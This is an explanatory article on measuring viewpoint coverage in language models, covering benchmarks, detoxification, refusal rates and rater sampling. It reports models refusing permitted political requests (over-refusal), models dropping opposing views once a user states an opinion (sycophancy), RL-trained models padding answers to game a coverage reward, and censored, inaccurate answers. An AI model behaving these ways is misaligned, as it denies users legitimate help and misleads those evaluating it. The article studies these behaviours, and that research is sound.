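The rank correlation between these two columns is only about 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and the judge ranked first. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68. The paper doesn't explain the judge's error. Perhaps Claude's answers mentioned many views in a way that the judge rated highly but that didn't make the people who held those views feel represented.

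In an appendix, the researchers used the judge to score three newer models that the participants had not rated. Grok 4 got 0.35, GPT-5.1 got 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.19, the lowest score of any model. These are rough estimates, since the judge's scores for the original eight models were off by 0.05 on average and by twice that for Claude. The appendix ranks these predictions alongside human scores for the older models, but the project website of Poole-Dayan and colleagues counts only the original eight as assessed. Newer models have since replaced all eleven, and no one has published human ratings of the current ones.

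### "My view is included" and "this answer speaks for me"

Participants could have read the word "represented" in the question in two ways. Someone who opposes abortion could say that an answer represents their view if it includes a fair statement of that view, or only if the whole answer says what they would say.

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to give several perspectives in one answer and wanted to test them on OvertonBench's questions. They objected to the original instructions, which have the judge estimate whether one person would feel represented by the entire response. They argue that under such instructions, an answer that takes one side often scores higher than one that describes several. They rewrote the instructions so that an answer gets a 4 if it states the person's view clearly and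 prominently enough, whatever else it contains, and a 3 if the view is present but diluted or buried.

Suppose people fall into three clusters on abortion: those who want it kept legal, those who want it allowed only early in pregnancy, and those who want it banned. One answer argues for keeping it legal. Another describes all three positions fairly without choosing one. People in every cluster would rate the second answer a 3, because they feel that it includes their view but represents it only partly.

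| Answer | "This answer speaks for me" | "My view is included" |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for keeping abortion legal | 1 of 3 views covered | 1 of 3 views covered |
| Describes all three positions | 0 of 3 views covered | 3 of 3 views covered |

The one-sided answer scores higher on the first test, and the balanced one scores higher on the second. The second test is closer to the definition by Sorensen and colleagues, under which a response should contain all the reasonable answers. The first test's advantage is that it catches caricatures, since people are unlikely to feel represented by a distorted version of their view.

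OvertonBench's maximum score of 1 may therefore be out of reach. The poster by Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrates that score with an imaginary answer that lists what some people think, what others think, and what a third group prefers. But the study included no such answer written by a human, so we don't know whether people would give it a 4. A low score could mean that models leave views out, or that people rarely feel represented by an answer that also includes arguments against their view. Asking participants separately whether an answer includes their view and whether they feel represented by it would show which explanation is right.

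Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their change alters what the test measures, and they treat it as an adjusted setting rather than a replacement. Their best score, 0.441 for GPT-5.4, therefore can't be compared with DeepSeek V3's 0.417. They also used a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw the participant's written view but none of their ratings. By their measure, a model with only 3 billion parameters scored 0.424, which would put it ahead of every model in the human study.

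GPT-5.4's score on the easier test is still surprisingly low, given that the prompt asked for multiple perspectives. This may be partly because the prompt suggested historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, which are ways of analyzing an issue rather than positions on it. An essay on gun control could cover all six without stating what gun owners want.

### Crowd discussions as the human reference

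*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its viewpoints from existing discussions instead of from recruited participants. Its dataset, WildSCOPE, has about 1,200 threads from three Reddit communities, on politics, economics and personal conduct. In the personal conduct community, AITA, people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly.

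The PluralEval method splits each comment into separate claims. A comment such as "You were rude, but your sister should have paid you back" contains two. A program then groups similar claims from the whole thread, and a language model summarizes each group in a sentence. These summaries are the human reference for the tested model's output. A model judge checks which summaries the output expresses, and coverage is the share expressed.

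Splitting the comments has an advantage over clustering people because two people can share a conclusion for different reasons, and PluralEval can credit each reason separately. However, the people who hold a view don't judge whether the output represents it, so PluralEval tests only whether the view is included.

The most important finding is that the models covered fewer of the views in the thread when the prompt included a user's belief, mainly because they left out opposing views. This extends the finding of Nogueira and colleagues that assistants often side with whoever is arguing with them. OvertonBench's questions do not reveal the user's opinion, so its scores may overstate the coverage that users who state their opinion would get.

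In a related test, models had to pick which of two opinions in a Reddit thread was more popular, as judged by votes. Mundada and colleagues report in their response to peer reviewers that, on AITA threads, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 77.4% of the time when the user stated no belief and 71.2% when the user stated one. These percentages measure knowledge of popularity, not how many viewpoints an answer covers, but they suggest that a user's stated opinion also makes the model less accurate about what other people think.

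The same exchange with reviewers describes several limits. The prompt asked models for a list, such as ten possible opinions about a situation, which makes coverage easier to achieve than a normal question does. The coverage test also used only threads with enough contradictory views. Two annotators checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 80%. In most of the errors, the judge accepted an opinion that was on the same subject but subtly different, so the coverage figures are probably too high. Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons between models remain valid because the judge is lenient with all of them. That is true only if it is equally lenient, and leniency would probably help a model that writes vague statements more than one that writes precise ones.

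One reviewer asked for evidence that people also see higher-scoring outputs as more diverse. The researchers replied that this is hard to test, because raters would have to know every view in the crowd. OvertonBench avoids the problem by asking each person only about their own view.

Reddit users also don't represent the general public. A reviewer noted that they are disproportionately male, and the researchers agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a benchmark can measure coverage only of viewpoints that its collection method can pick up. They want every such benchmark to record who accepted each perspective as reasonable, because those people determine which perspectives count.

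### Views that nobody holds

If a metric measures only coverage, it gives an answer credit for every real view it includes and doesn't penalize it for including any others. The best strategy is then to include every view, however implausible, which would mislead readers about what people actually disagree on.

The usual remedy is to report precision next to coverage:

Precision = (views in the answer that people in the reference hold) / (all views in the answer)

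Suppose people hold five views on an issue. One answer gives three of them and nothing else, so its coverage is 0.6 and its precision is 1. Another gives all five plus seven views that nobody holds, so its coverage is 1 but its precision is 5/12, or 0.42. The second answer has higher coverage, but the first has a higher F1 score, which combines the two measures (0.75 versus 0.59). PluralEval includes precision, but OvertonBench doesn't, so an invented view lowers an answer's OvertonBench score only if it makes participants feel less well represented.

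The danger is greatest when developers train a model to increase its coverage. Fu and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores several answers to the same prompt and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score depended mainly on the share of reference perspectives that an answer matched. When it depended only on this share and on formatting, answers kept getting longer during training because the model padded them to raise its coverage. Adding a smaller reward for uniqueness, the share of an answer's perspectives that do not repeat one another, stopped this growth. The finished models wrote answers of about 310 to 350 tokens, compared with nearly 900 for the wordiest model in the study.

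The uniqueness reward discourages a model from repeating views but not from inventing them, since an invented view usually differs from the others. When asked about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed, one of the trained models listed 13 perspectives, including that the theft might invade the privacy of public officials. Few people who object to such a theft would give that reason. The reference perspectives do not prevent this either, because a language model wrote them and people only reviewed them.

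In *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark that combines arguments from the debate site Kialo with Reddit discussions, leading models tended to overestimate the number of viewpoints. This is an error in understanding arguments, but a model that mistakes two phrasings of one opinion for two opinions could easily make the same mistake when it writes answers.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured how coverage and invention change together, although on creative tasks rather than contested topics. In one task, people and models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects. Coverage was the share of human responses that had a similar model response. The in-boundary rate, which works like precision, was the share of model responses similar to at least one human response. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, increased average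 coverage from 0.21 to 0.50 but lowered the in-boundary rate from 0.97 to 0.92.

They also scored a second group of people against the first, which gave a coverage of 0.89 and an in-boundary rate of 0.90. About a tenth of the second group's responses therefore resembled nothing in the reference. An unmatched view in a model's answer may likewise be a real opinion that the reference lacks, like the point about animal populations that earned no credit in DebateQA. Researchers could show the unmatched views to new respondents and count how many agree with each one. They could also score a second group of people in the same way, which would give a more realistic target than 1 on both measures.

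## Conflicts between lowering toxicity and representing opinions

A model that refuses every question produces no toxic answers but also represents no viewpoints, so a developer who trains only against toxicity can reduce coverage without noticing. A filter that reacts to identity words such as "gay" can also reduce coverage, by removing harmless text by and about gay people along with the insults. Better training and classifiers can reduce both problems, but developers still have to decide how a model should treat a view that is widely held and itself demeaning.

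### Early attempts to control answers on sensitive topics

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI showed that a small dataset could change how a model handles sensitive topics. They chose eight categories, such as health, injustice and political opinion, and wrote a position for each. They wanted the model to be nonpartisan on politics unless a view undermines human rights or law, and to oppose non-conventional medicine as a scientific alternative to medical treatment. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on 80 questions answered by a professional writer. Ten of the questions targeted topics on which the models had done badly.

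Perspective API scored the models' answers to 40 new questions for toxicity, and three raters, who didn't know which model had written each answer, scored from 1 to 5 how well it matched the written position. The fine-tuned models did better than the original models on both measures, and the largest model improved most. Models fine-tuned instead on passages from books and Wikipedia fell between these and the original models on toxicity, so fine-tuning on good prose explains only part of the reduction.

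Neither measure could have detected a missing viewpoint. An answer that dismissed herbal medicine could get a toxicity score near 0 and an adherence score of 5 while leaving out the views of people who rely on it. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that their positions reflect a single cultural lens, that of the United States, and that choosing positions for large groups "risks marginalizing minority voices". They still thought they had to choose because, as they write about injustice, "lack of a position is still a position".

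Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, wanted chatbots to express no opinions on sensitive topics. Their taxonomy of unsafe replies includes "sensitive topic continuation", in which a chatbot follows the user onto a sensitive topic and expresses a view or preference, such as calling Donald Trump a liar when a user asks about him. By this standard, a polite argument for legal abortion is unsafe. An answer that only reports what other people think might pass, and a refusal certainly would. Sun and colleagues left this category out of their dataset of 11,000 exchanges because people in different regions and cultures disagree about which topics are sensitive.

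A year later, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness could produce models that were extremely avoidant on sensitive topics or models that almost always engaged. Crowd workers compared pairs of replies, choosing the more helpful one in some conversations and the more harmful one in others. A preference model (another name for a reward model) trained mainly on one kind of choice did much worse than chance at predicting the other kind.

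The researchers suspected that the training data made the conflict worse than necessary. Crowd workers had marked many replies as harmful, but the data contained few examples of handling difficult requests well, so the model mostly learned what to avoid. Larger preference models handled a mixture of the two goals better.

Bai and colleagues tried their finished model on the PALMS questions. It declined to say who the most beautiful person is. Asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it first said it had no opinion, then explained that same-sex marriage was legal throughout the United States and that 60% of Americans supported it. A test that checks only for a disclaimer might count this answer as a refusal, although it contains useful information about public opinion. But the answer gives no reasons for either side, so an opponent of same-sex marriage would learn only that most people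 disagree.

### What detoxification removed

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) provide the most detailed evidence on the drawbacks of lowering toxicity in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text and tried several ways of making it less toxic. One method removed every training document whose Perspective toxicity score was above a cutoff. The strictest cutoff, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. Another method had the model write up to four continuations of a prompt and kept the first that a second classifier scored as almost certainly harmless.

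By the usual measure, this worked extremely well. On the non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, combining both methods reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 44% for the original model to 1%.

Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per method. The raters also found the detoxified models less toxic on average. But most continuations that still scored above 0.75 after strong detoxification were harmless, according to the raters. In the model trained with the strictest cutoff, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

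Part of this conflict arises because a Perspective score of 0.7 is weak evidence of toxicity where toxic text is rare. For example, a classifier might flag 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's texts are toxic, about 90% of the flagged texts really are toxic, but this falls to about 29% when only 0.5% of the model's texts are toxic. A developer who keeps training the model to lower the score after that is mostly teaching it to avoid harmless text that the classifier flags.

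Welbl and colleagues measured how much filtering had worsened the models' predictions of existing text. They used the loss, which is the average of −ln(p) over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With the strictest cutoff, the loss rose by 0.17 on the documents that Perspective scored as least toxic and by 0.90 on those it scored as most toxic. On average, the model therefore gave the correct token about 84% of its former probability on the least toxic documents and 41% on the most toxic.

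Some of the decline in prediction after filtering is intended, since a model that has seen little abuse should be bad at predicting it. The uneven effect on different groups is harder to defend. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models were worse at predicting the sentences about female actors. Among the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest for the original model to predict, but filtering worsened predictions of that text the most. Filtering also worsened predictions of tweets in African-American English more than those of tweets in White-aligned English, although the original model was already much worse at predicting tweets in African-American English.

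The automatic scores were misleading here too. When Welbl and colleagues used these tweets as prompts, the scores put the filtered model's chance of at least one toxic continuation at 22% for African-American English and 14% for White-aligned English, but human raters found no clear difference between the two.

A small rise in loss doesn't prove that a filter is harmless, either. If a filter makes a text of n tokens k times less likely, the loss on that text rises by

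ln(k) / n

If a filter makes a 100-token text 100 times less likely, the model's loss on that text rises by only about 0.05 nats per token. A filter could therefore almost stop a model from writing about a group while barely changing its loss on text about that group.

These experiments used a small model that only continued text, and they measured its ability to write about people rather than to represent their opinions. A model that writes poorly about a group will probably also describe that group's opinions poorly, but Welbl and colleagues did not test this.

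### How often models refuse

Once developers began training chatbots to decline harmful requests, refusals became a bigger concern than filtered training data. Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, gave seven open chatbots the beginnings of questions about more than 170 social groups, such as "Why are older women", and recorded how each model finished them. They left refusals out of the toxicity count. These are the results without any added safety instructions:

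| Model | Refused | Toxic responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 71.6% | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0% | 6 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 40.4% | 1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 18.3% | 6 |
| Sailor 7B | 8.4% | 12 |
| Starling 7B | 7.0% | 0 |
| Falcon 7B | 0% | 162 |

Starling, which was about 13 times as likely to respond as to refuse, shows that a model can avoid toxicity without refusing much. The exact refusal rates are uncertain because a second detection method agreed with the first on only 79% of the responses and put Falcon's refusal rate at 29% instead of 0%. Falcon often completed a stereotype and then apologized, which is both toxic and, in a sense, a refusal. For example, it asked why Black women are so angry and then added that it could not respond.

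Refusals also depended on particular words in the prompt. Several models consistently refused prompts about gay people but rarely refused those about bisexual or asexual people. Many of the prompts invite a stereotype, so refusing them is often reasonable, but there is no obvious reason to treat these groups differently.

More recent tests cover politics directly. In the paired-prompt test described in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick refused 9% of requests, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, and Grok 4 refused almost none. These figures suggest that refusals had become rare, at least on American politics.

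The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by contrast, reports that models more often refused to criticize authorities in places that restrict such criticism. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models in March 2026 with requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five, including China and Saudi Arabia, enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, and five, including Chile and the United States, do not. The models refused to write a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones, although the researchers wrote in English from an address in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% and 59% of the time, respectively. It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping.

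The same model's refusal rates of 3% and 59% could differ for several reasons. Anthropic and the Board used different tasks, and Anthropic gave Claude its usual instructions while the Board gave it a generic instruction to be helpful. Whatever the cause, a single refusal rate can't describe how a model behaves on contested topics in general.

The Board's figure for opinions needs even more care, because the Board counted an answer as a refusal if it described both sides without giving a verdict. Such an answer could get full marks on a test of viewpoint coverage. When the researchers asked for a yes or no on whether a government deserved support, for example, the models "refused" 41% of the time in both kinds of place. That is a reasonable measure of how often the models failed to follow the instruction, but it overstates how often they gave no substantive answer.

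Counting refusals can also understate how much information is missing from a model's answers. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60%, DeepSeek about 36% and GPT-4o none. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another answer explained internet policy in China without mentioning censorship. Both answers would pass tests for toxicity and refusals. Pan and Xu can't prove that regulation caused the pattern, but the gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on less sensitive questions, as one would expect if regulation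 were the cause.

### Which views deserve a place in the answer

To measure how much a refusal or a filter reduces the representation of opinion, we must first decide which views an answer should have included. Sorensen and colleagues place a view in the Overton window if a significant part of the population would accept it, but they give no number for "significant", and their definition does not exclude toxic views.

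A rule that selects views only by how many people hold them can admit a hostile view and exclude the view of the people it is about. Suppose 30% of a country's adults think that people of a certain religion make bad citizens and should not be allowed to immigrate. The popularity rule would include this view in an answer about immigration. If followers of that religion are 1% of the population and "significant" means at least 5%, their own view falls outside the window unless enough other people share it.

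Chang and colleagues instead follow Wikipedia's rule, which is to include all significant views that reliable sources have published, in fair proportion. This would make it easier to include the minority, provided reliable sources report what its members think. The rule would probably admit the hostile view too, and it shifts the dispute to which sources are reliable. Under Solaiman and Dennison's positions, the model would oppose the hostile view as a prejudice against a religious group. Anthropic wants Claude to give the best case for "most viewpoints" on request, in terms that their supporters would recognize. The word "most" implies exceptions, but the company's post doesn't list them.

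The case for reporting the hostile view in civil words is that readers who don't know that 30% of adults hold it will misunderstand the country's politics, and opponents can't answer an argument they have never seen. A model can describe a view without endorsing it, as newspapers do when they report polls. Leaving the view out can also harm the people who hold it. Chang and colleagues warn that standard refusals on controversial topics can cause "erasure harm", and some of the 30% might reasonably conclude that the model was hiding their opinion.

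Civil wording can make a demeaning claim sound more respectable than it is. If a chatbot calmly explains why followers of a religion make bad citizens, the explanation may hurt followers who read it as much as a rude one would. *Jagged Judges* defines toxicity to include seemingly neutral statements that marginalize a group, so the explanation could count as toxic whatever its tone. Polite rewording may also misrepresent the view. If its supporters are moved mainly by contempt, a summary about "concerns over integration" makes their motives look better than they are.

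One useful test is whether a statement still expresses a policy view once the insult is removed. "Throw the parasites out" does, because a model can describe and defend reducing immigration without demeaning anyone. "They are inferior to us" contains no such policy and is demeaning however it is worded. The case for including views of the first kind seems clearly stronger. For the second kind, the best answer is probably to report that the belief exists and how common it is, attribute it to those who hold it, and include replies from the people it describes, without composing the best argument for it. This is a value judgment, and people who think any repetition of such a claim does harm will reject it.

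### Reporting refusals, toxicity and coverage together

None of the studies in this section reports refusals, toxicity and viewpoint coverage for the same answers. Anthropic's test comes fairly close. It measures refusals, even-handedness and acknowledgment of opposing views, but not toxicity, and it doesn't check answers against a list of views that people hold. The next table shows how the three measures would distinguish five hypothetical answers on abortion. It assumes three views (legal, legal only early in pregnancy, and banned) and counts a view as covered if the answer states it fairly.

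| Answer | Refused? | Toxic? | Views covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss abortion | Yes | No | 0 of 3 |
| Argues politely for legal abortion | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Makes the same argument and insults opponents | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Describes all three views civilly | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Describes all three views, then calls one camp stupid | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |

The refusal column matters because an evasive or false answer, like a refusal, can cover none of the views, but a developer would need to fix it differently.

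How researchers average the results makes a large difference. If a model refuses a share r of the questions, a share t of its actual answers are toxic, and those answers cover a share c of the views on average, then over all questions

Toxicity = (1 − r)·t

Coverage = (1 − r)·c

Suppose model A refuses 60% of the questions, and 5% of its answers are toxic. Model B refuses none, and 3% of its answers are toxic. Over all questions, A's toxicity rate is 2% and B's is 3%, so A looks safer even though its answers are more often toxic. If A's answers cover 70% of the views on average and B's cover 60%, A also looks better on coverage when refusals are excluded. If refusals count as zero coverage, A's average falls to 28% and B's stays at 60%.

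Leidinger and Rogers exclude refusals when they measure toxicity, so a refusal doesn't count as a non-toxic answer. But a model that refuses the hardest questions is then scored only on easier ones, so researchers should also compare two models on the questions that both answered.

To find out whether lowering toxicity conflicts with covering more views, researchers would need to collect many answers to the same question and check whether those that cover more views are also more often toxic. Averages can't show this. If the broader answers are more often toxic, the next step is to find out which view accounts for the toxicity and have people read the sentences that state it, including some people from the group the view is about. If these readers object only to the wording, the developer can fix it. If they object to a civil and accurate report of what other people believe, the developer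 has to choose between respecting their objection and giving a complete account of public opinion, and should say which it chose.

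## What a small pool of people can show about public opinion

Many of the datasets described so far have only a few dozen volunteers per question, and some have five. Such a pool can misrepresent public opinion in three ways. By chance, it may include too many people from one side. It may include nobody who holds a less common view. And people who volunteer may think differently from people who don't. Recruiting more people in the same way reduces the first two problems but not the third.

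### Random error and missing views

Suppose researchers pick n people at random from a population in which a share p favors legal abortion. The margin of error is

Margin = 1.96 · √(p·(1 − p) / n)

If the researchers repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the results would differ from the true share by no more than the margin of error. The margin is largest when the public splits evenly.

Missing views need a different formula. If a share v of the population holds a view, the chance that nobody in a random group of n holds it is

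(1 − v)^n

| People | Margin for an even split | Chance that a 5% view is absent | Possible support for a view that nobody in the group holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±44 points (rough) | 0.77 | up to 45% |
| 20 | ±22 points | 0.36 | up to 14% |
| 60 | ±13 points | 0.05 | up to 5% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | almost 0 | up to 0.3% |

The last column gives the level of support at which a group of that size would miss a view 5% of the time. One sincere person is enough to show that a view exists, but a view's absence from a group of 20 is only weak evidence that it is rare. The chance of missing at least one view also grows with the number of views. If five separate views have 5% support each, a random group of 60 will miss at least one of them about 21% of the time.

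The number of people needed therefore depends on the question. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of polarization improved little beyond about 20 raters per item. Twenty people may well show that opinion is divided, but they can't show whether the split is 50/50 or 65/35. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) argues that capturing a population's beliefs about a single item takes dozens, if not hundreds, of its members. It cites a toxicity study with 641 raters but only 15 texts.

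### Why a bigger pool can still be wrong

All of these figures assume a random sample. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) shows how wrong a large survey can be without one. It compares three surveys with official records of how many US adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, had a margin of error too small to see on a graph, but its estimate was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021. A survey by Axios and the polling company Ipsos was off by 4.2 points, with only about 1,000 responses at a time from a panel recruited by mail from random addresses.

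A simple calculation shows why the extra responses didn't help. Let b be the bias, the difference between the average answer of the kind of people who join the pool and the average answer of the public. The expected squared error of the result is b² plus the random part, p(1 − p)/n. The pool is therefore about as accurate as a random sample of this many people:

Worth = p·(1 − p) / (b² + p·(1 − p)/n)

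With an even split of opinion and a bias of 6 points, a pool of 60 people is as accurate as a random sample of 32, a pool of 1,000 is as accurate as a random sample of 65, and a pool of a million is as accurate as a random sample of 69. No pool with that bias can match a random sample of more than 0.25/0.06², or about 69 people. With a bias of 17 points the limit is about 9, which fits the estimate by Bradley and colleagues that the Facebook survey in April 2021 was less accurate than a random sample of 10 people.

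An average error of six points is realistic for samples of volunteers. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* put the same questions to six samples of about 5,000 US adults each in 2021 and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government data. Three samples came from panels that recruit at random addresses, and their average error was 2.6 points. The other three were online volunteers, recruited with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and education, and their average error was 5.8 points even after weighting. With 5,000 people, chance alone should cause an average error below 1 point, so most of the error in both kinds of sample had other causes. The volunteer samples were more accurate on turnout in the 2020 election, which they estimated to within about 3 points, while the random panels overestimated it by 8 or 9.

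The benchmarks cover facts such as voting and employment, because there is no official record of what people think about abortion. Pew also didn't name the companies that supplied the volunteers. The bias of a Prolific sample on a contested topic could therefore be smaller or larger than 6 points, and researchers usually can't measure it.

An election is one of the few occasions when researchers can check a sample's opinions against a known result. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined 60,000 respondents from YouGov, the company that supplied the national samples for Zhang and colleagues. YouGov had matched the respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race, but they still included too few Trump voters. For estimating Trump's share of the vote, the 4,222 respondents in Texas were only as informative as 19 randomly chosen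 people, and the 88 in Wyoming were as informative as 17. These figures exaggerate the problem because they include people who didn't vote, but the polls still underestimated Trump when Chooi counted only confirmed voters. Weights based partly on the election result removed most of the error, but a benchmark on abortion has no election result to use.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the Facebook survey's team, argues that no single number can summarize whether a survey suits every purpose, and that a biased survey may still track trends. Similarly, a benchmark with a skewed pool can still rank models correctly if the skew raises every model's score by the same amount. But the bias has to stay constant, and in the vaccine surveys it did not. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so its trend was wrong too. In a benchmark, a pool with too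 many liberals would probably rate left-leaning models higher, which would change the ranking.

A skewed pool is also more likely to miss a view altogether. If 5% of the public holds a view, but those people are half as likely as others to join, they make up about 2.5% of those who join, and the chance that a pool of 60 includes none of them rises from 5% to 22%.

### What weighting repairs and what it costs

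When the skew comes from having the wrong mix of known groups, weighting can correct it. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied this survey method to annotators. They divide the annotators into groups and give each person the weight

w = (group's share of the population) / (group's share of the pool)

In an example from Eckman and colleagues, half the population is quick to see language as offensive and half is slow, but a pool of nine raters has six slow people and three quick ones. To match the population, each slow person gets a weight of 0.5/0.667 = 0.75, and each quick person gets 0.5/0.333 = 1.5. Eckman and colleagues then achieve the same balance by duplicating the three quick people's ratings, which brings the total to 12.

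Twelve ratings from nine people do not contain the information of 12 people, or even of nine. The usual measure of this cost is a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish:

Effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the nine annotators, Σw is 9 and Σw² is 6 × 0.5625 + 3 × 2.25 = 10.125, so the effective sample size is 81/10.125 = 8. The loss is small because the weights are similar. Suppose that people without a degree are 60% of a population but only 6 of the 60 people in a pool. Each of those six gets a weight of 6 and each of the other 54 gets 0.44, so six people's answers make up 60% of the estimate. The effective sample size falls to about 16, and the margin of error for an even split widens from ±13 to ±25 points.

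Eckman and colleagues tested their method on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators. Classifiers trained on the skewed pools were worse at predicting what share of people would call a tweet offensive, and copying the ratings fixed this. A standard accuracy score, which checks only yes-or-no labels, was almost the same for all the pools, so it would not have revealed the skew. The correction did not help overall for hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, though it showed signs of helping on the tweets that most divided annotators. The simulation also favors the method, because the quick people in the pool rate tweets exactly as the quick people outside it do.

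Real volunteers may not resemble the rest of their group. OPRE (2024), the research office of a US government agency for children and families, warns that weighting methods for volunteer samples need strong assumptions to remove selection bias. These assumptions failed in the second large survey that Bradley and colleagues examined, which the US Census Bureau ran. The survey had about 75,000 responses per round, and weighting by education, ethnicity and other traits reduced its effective size to roughly 16,000. Even after weighting, its estimate of vaccine uptake was 14 percentage points too high. Kish's formula, which gives the effective size, accounts only for the extra random error from weighting and not for the remaining bias.

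Weighting also cannot make up for groups or views missing from the pool. If no one in the pool belongs to a group, there are no responses to weight more heavily, and a view that nobody expressed has a share of zero under any weights.

Kish's formula also helps when ratings are unevenly spread across annotators. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that crowdsourcing projects often let one person rate as many items as they like, so a dataset may mainly reflect its most prolific annotators. Suppose 100 people produce 10,000 ratings, but five of them produce half. Weighting each person by their number of ratings gives an effective pool of about 19 people, so reporting "100 annotators" would be true but misleading.

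### DELPHI's guesses about the public

*DELPHI* (Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues, 2023), one of the sources of DebateQA's questions, identified controversial questions by having annotators predict the public's reaction instead of surveying the public. It assigned each of 29,201 Quora questions to five in-house annotators, who judged how likely the question was to provoke a strong emotional reaction from the general public, and how likely people were to have diverse and opposing opinions about it. The instructions specified the public of the "Western world". A question counted as highly controversial if its average was at least 4.0 on both ratings, and 2,281 questions (7.8%) qualified.

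An annotator who says that "Does God exist?" would divide people is guessing at other people's opinions. Five such guesses are better than a survey of five people in one respect, because they can account for views that none of the five holds. An annotator with no strong view on abortion can still know that millions of Americans have one, so the formula for missing views does not apply to these guesses.

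The annotators may all guess wrong in the same way. All of them were native English speakers who had spent much of their lives in an English-speaking country in Western Europe, which mostly means Britain or Ireland. If people there underestimate how sharply gun control divides Texans, 50 more annotators from the same countries will probably underestimate it too.

Random error also affects the ratings. Agreement between the annotators was only about 0.35, where 1 is perfect, and changing one person's rating by one point moves the average of five ratings by 0.2, enough to change the label of a borderline question. The averages were steadier than the individual ratings. When two questions had the same meaning but different wording, their averages differed by less than 1 point about 85% of the time.

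DELPHI is therefore a reasonable source of questions worth asking, but its labels are not evidence of how many people take each side, because nobody in the project asked people for their own opinions.

### Why OvertonBench's leader changed

OvertonBench collects the opinions of about 60 participants per question, so a view held by 5% of the population would have about three supporters among them. Even if the sample were random, there would be a 19% chance that it included at most one supporter. If exactly three of the 60 hold the view, a 95% confidence interval for its support in the population runs from about 1% to 14%.

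The coverage score is unreliable for the same reason. Suppose 70% of the people who hold a view would rate an answer 5 and the rest would rate it 3. Their average is 4.4, so the answer should count as covering the view. But with only three raters, the average falls below 4 about 22% of the time, and the view counts as missing.

Single-person clusters make this worse. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight clusters and so scored 0.50, half the maximum. According to the detailed results of Poole-Dayan and colleagues, those four clusters together contained 6.8% of the participants, which is about four people, or one per cluster, so the score came from four individual ratings.

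In the pilot by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which had 100 people and 30 political questions, o4-mini came first, but DeepSeek V3 came first in the full study, which had 1,208 people and 60 questions. The results for each set of questions suggest an explanation other than chance error in the small pilot.

| | Pilot, 30 political questions | Full study, 15 political questions | Full study, 45 PRISM questions | Full study, all 60 |
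|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per question | about 10 | about 60 | about 60 | about 60 |
| First place | o4-mini | o4-mini | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Below the others | Near the average | Last | Last |

On the political questions, o4-mini stayed in first place with six times as many people per question. The overall leader changed because three quarters of the questions in the full study came from PRISM, where DeepSeek V3 did much better. Before statistical adjustment, o4-mini scored 0.374 on the political questions and 0.400 on the PRISM ones, and DeepSeek V3 scored 0.240 and 0.498. If political questions make up a share s of the test, o4-mini is ahead when

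0.374·s + 0.400·(1 − s) > 0.240·s + 0.498·(1 − s)

This is true when s is more than about 42%. The actual share is 25%. With the same participants, o4-mini could win if the mix of questions changed.

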